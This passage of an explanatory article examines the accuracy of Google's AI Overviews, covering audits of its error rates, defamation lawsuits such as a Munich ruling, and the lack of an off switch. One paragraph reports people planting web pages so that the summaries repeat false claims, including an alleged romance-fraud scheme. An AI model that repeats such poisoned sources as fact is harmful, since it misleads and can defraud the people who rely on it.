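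In other cases the sources are poor. Bob Marley's home became a museum in May 1986, but Google gave the year as 1987. Of the three pages it cited, a Facebook post gave no date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both years.

The best-known wrong answers date from the 2024 launch, when AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza and eating rocks. The first came from a joke on Reddit and the second from a satirical article. Google responded by showing fewer summaries for nonsensical questions, drawing less on satire, and limiting material from forums and social media where it might give misleading advice. Google still used those sites, and Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in tests between October 2025 and February 2026.

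People can also plant false information. Germain published a blog post ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and within a day Google was repeating it. No other page existed to contradict him. Google replied that most such examples were searches nobody would really make. That is fair for hot dogs, but people often look up someone they met on a dating site, and there may be just as little online about that person. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reported an FBI allegation that an Oregon man had manipulated AI Overviews into presenting him as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

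Finally, the model can make a claim that appears in none of its sources, often by mixing up two companies or people. Most lawsuits against Google over AI answers concern false statements about a named person or business.

Better sources would not prevent every wrong answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, and the sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the other results on the same pages. But the quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the summaries reflected them.

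### How often AI Overviews are wrong

In a recent audit for The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi checked whether Google's AI answers were right. Another recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, checked whether the pages Google cited supported each claim in an answer.

| | Oumi | *Measuring Google AI Overviews* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,326 from SimpleQA, a standard test of factual knowledge | 55,393 trending US queries, of which 7,583 showed an AI Overview |
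| Dates | October 2025 and February 2026 | March 13 to April 21, 2026 |
| Grader | Oumi's own AI model | Another company's AI model, which agreed with human graders on 98 of 100 sample claims |
| Result | 15% of answers wrong in October, 9% in February | 11.0% of 98,020 claims unsupported, including 2.7% that a source contradicted |

Oumi's 9% error rate is probably too high for everyday questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explained that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed. However, the test was designed for models without internet access, which should make it easier for Google. Google objected that the test contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The improvement from 15% to 9% is more reliable than either figure, because Oumi used the same test both times.

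Oumi also found that the answers had become harder to check. In October, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers, and by February that share was 56%. Google's answers became more accurate over the same period, but combining the accuracy and support figures shows that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

Most of the claims in the second audit's 11%, or 7.0% of all claims, did not appear in the cited pages the researchers could read, so the 11% is not an error rate. One such claim, that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on a site called AXS, may well be true. Some of these claims may also have had support on social media pages, which AI Overviews cite often but the researchers left out. A further 1.4% of all claims had sources that disagreed.

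A source contradicted only 2.7% of claims, but the share of AI Overviews with at least one contradicted claim could be well above that, because the average Overview contained 13 claims. If each contradicted claim had been in a different Overview, about 35% of Overviews would have had one. The true share was lower because some Overviews must have had several.

At Google's scale, even a low error rate produces many wrong answers. The Star reported Oumi's estimate of tens of millions an hour. Google's 5 trillion searches a year come to about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of those answers wrong. But this assumes that every search shows an AI Overview. If 13.7% do, as in the second audit, the total is about 7 million an hour. If two-fifths do, as in the browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen, it is about 20 million. Easier questions would lower both figures.

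Errors are also more likely in searches worded as questions, because AI Overviews appeared for 65% of those and for fewer than 10% of the rest. The redesign encourages people to write full questions, so it probably exposes them to more AI answers and more mistakes.

Both audits covered only AI Overviews. Google says these summaries "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model works from web pages. Google's own tests partly support this. Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in those tests, and Google says AI Overviews do better because they search first. AI Mode also searches first, but its longer answers and follow-up questions create more chances for mistakes.

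### Lawsuits over false statements

German courts had generally not expected search engines to check the pages they link to. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026).

The case concerned two related publishers. When someone typed the name of their online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then began with "Yes", described the supposed scams and advised readers on what to do about them. The model had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, mentioned neither publisher.

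The court held that the summary was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since no website had written the accusation.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to check a statement doesn't excuse it, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. It also observed that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This is awkward for Google's business as well as its lawyers, because Google advises users in small print under each AI Overview to double-check it, while the feature saves time mainly for people who don't check.

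*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the court's theory of liability far from ordinary. The immediate burden on Google is smaller than that suggests. The ruling is a temporary injunction covering two companies, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court also left open whether Google has to check a summary only after someone complains. These publishers had complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address, and a similar summary was still appearing on February 10. Prompt corrections might therefore protect Google from many such claims, though it would need people to investigate complaints.

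So (2026) reported in June, in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, that Google planned to appeal. A spokesperson quoted by the trade magazine Security Management said "the overwhelming majority of responses" were accurate. Google also repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", the argument the court had just rejected, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

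Cases in the United States and Canada have moved more slowly. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 after customers canceled contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the customers had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, but no such lawsuit had ever existed. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, described the company's case as considerably stronger because of its economic losses.

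A man in Illinois sued over an AI Overview that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for several murders. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that a motion to dismiss was pending in November 2025. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sought $1.5 million over a summary that he said falsely identified him as a sex offender, but he ended his lawsuit on July 29, 2026 (105.9 The Region, 2026).

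That same month, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his defamation case against Google over its older chatbot, Bard, which he says falsely accused him of sexual assault. The judge said the case opened "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this stage on ordinary principles, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling therefore gives little indication of who would win a trial over an AI Overview.

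### No switch for users

Google offers no setting to turn off AI Overviews or AI Mode. Rijo described the Web tab as the main workaround, but users have to know it exists. People also share tricks online for avoiding the AI features, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public.

Google responds that it doesn't show an AI summary on every query, and the second audit supports this. Google says it shows one only where it adds something to the ordinary results, and that it limits summaries on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics. In the audit, only 7.5% of political queries produced a summary. But 26.6% of health queries did, about twice the average, so Google's caution doesn't extend to every subject where a mistake could hurt someone. Showing fewer summaries also doesn't satisfy users who never want one.

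The lack of an off switch for AI Mode is a little surprising commercially, since people who turned it off might well be more profitable at first. Google probably worries that they would never get used to asking it long questions, and might one day take those questions to ChatGPT.

Schools also want more control. Lichtenberg reported that school districts in some of the largest US cities have "balked at Google's AI-laced search for students". When an interviewer raised this with Fox in December, he replied that he had two sons and saw "an enormous opportunity for AI in education". But a district can want AI tutoring and still object to a search engine that answers homework questions.

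The nonprofit Common Sense Media gave the districts some support in July 2026. It ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on, and rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk" for children. The AI completed homework, gave inaccurate information, explained how to make deepfakes, and handled questions about mental health crises badly, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). Google disputed the report. Testers looking for failures will find more of them than most children would, so the rating is better evidence of how bad the answers can get than of how often that happens.

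### Complaints and usage

Reid told NPR that people "don't want either just an AI or the web" but "a mix of both". Part of Google's evidence is how many people use its AI features, including more than a billion a month for AI Mode. Meghna Chakrabarti, the host of On Point, called it disingenuous to present the change as a response to demand when Google is on almost every computer.

She has a point about the numbers. The user count for AI Overviews doesn't show that people want them, because the summaries appear without anyone asking. AI Mode's count was better evidence of demand before the redesign, when people mostly had to choose to open it.

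People's behavior after reading an answer is also hard to interpret. Germain said that about 60% of searches now end without a click, and he took this to mean that people are satisfied. Some surely are, but others may have given up, or believed something false and had no reason to look further.

Complaints are also a poor guide to what most people want, because satisfied users rarely say so. If 2% of AI Overviews' 2.5 billion monthly users disliked them, that would be 50 million people, enough to fill many forums with complaints even if the other 98% were happy or didn't care.

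The browser experiments are more useful, because they changed what people saw. Participants didn't miss AI Overviews, but those confined to AI Mode were less satisfied and turned to rivals more often. That suggests many people are fairly indifferent to the summaries but dislike losing the links altogether.

An off switch would give Google evidence from ordinary use, but it would be inconclusive because most people never change a default. If only 3% turned the AI off, the other 97% might like it or might never have opened the settings. Google could run a fairer test by asking a random group of users to choose between AI answers and plain links, with neither selected in advance, and asking them again a month later.
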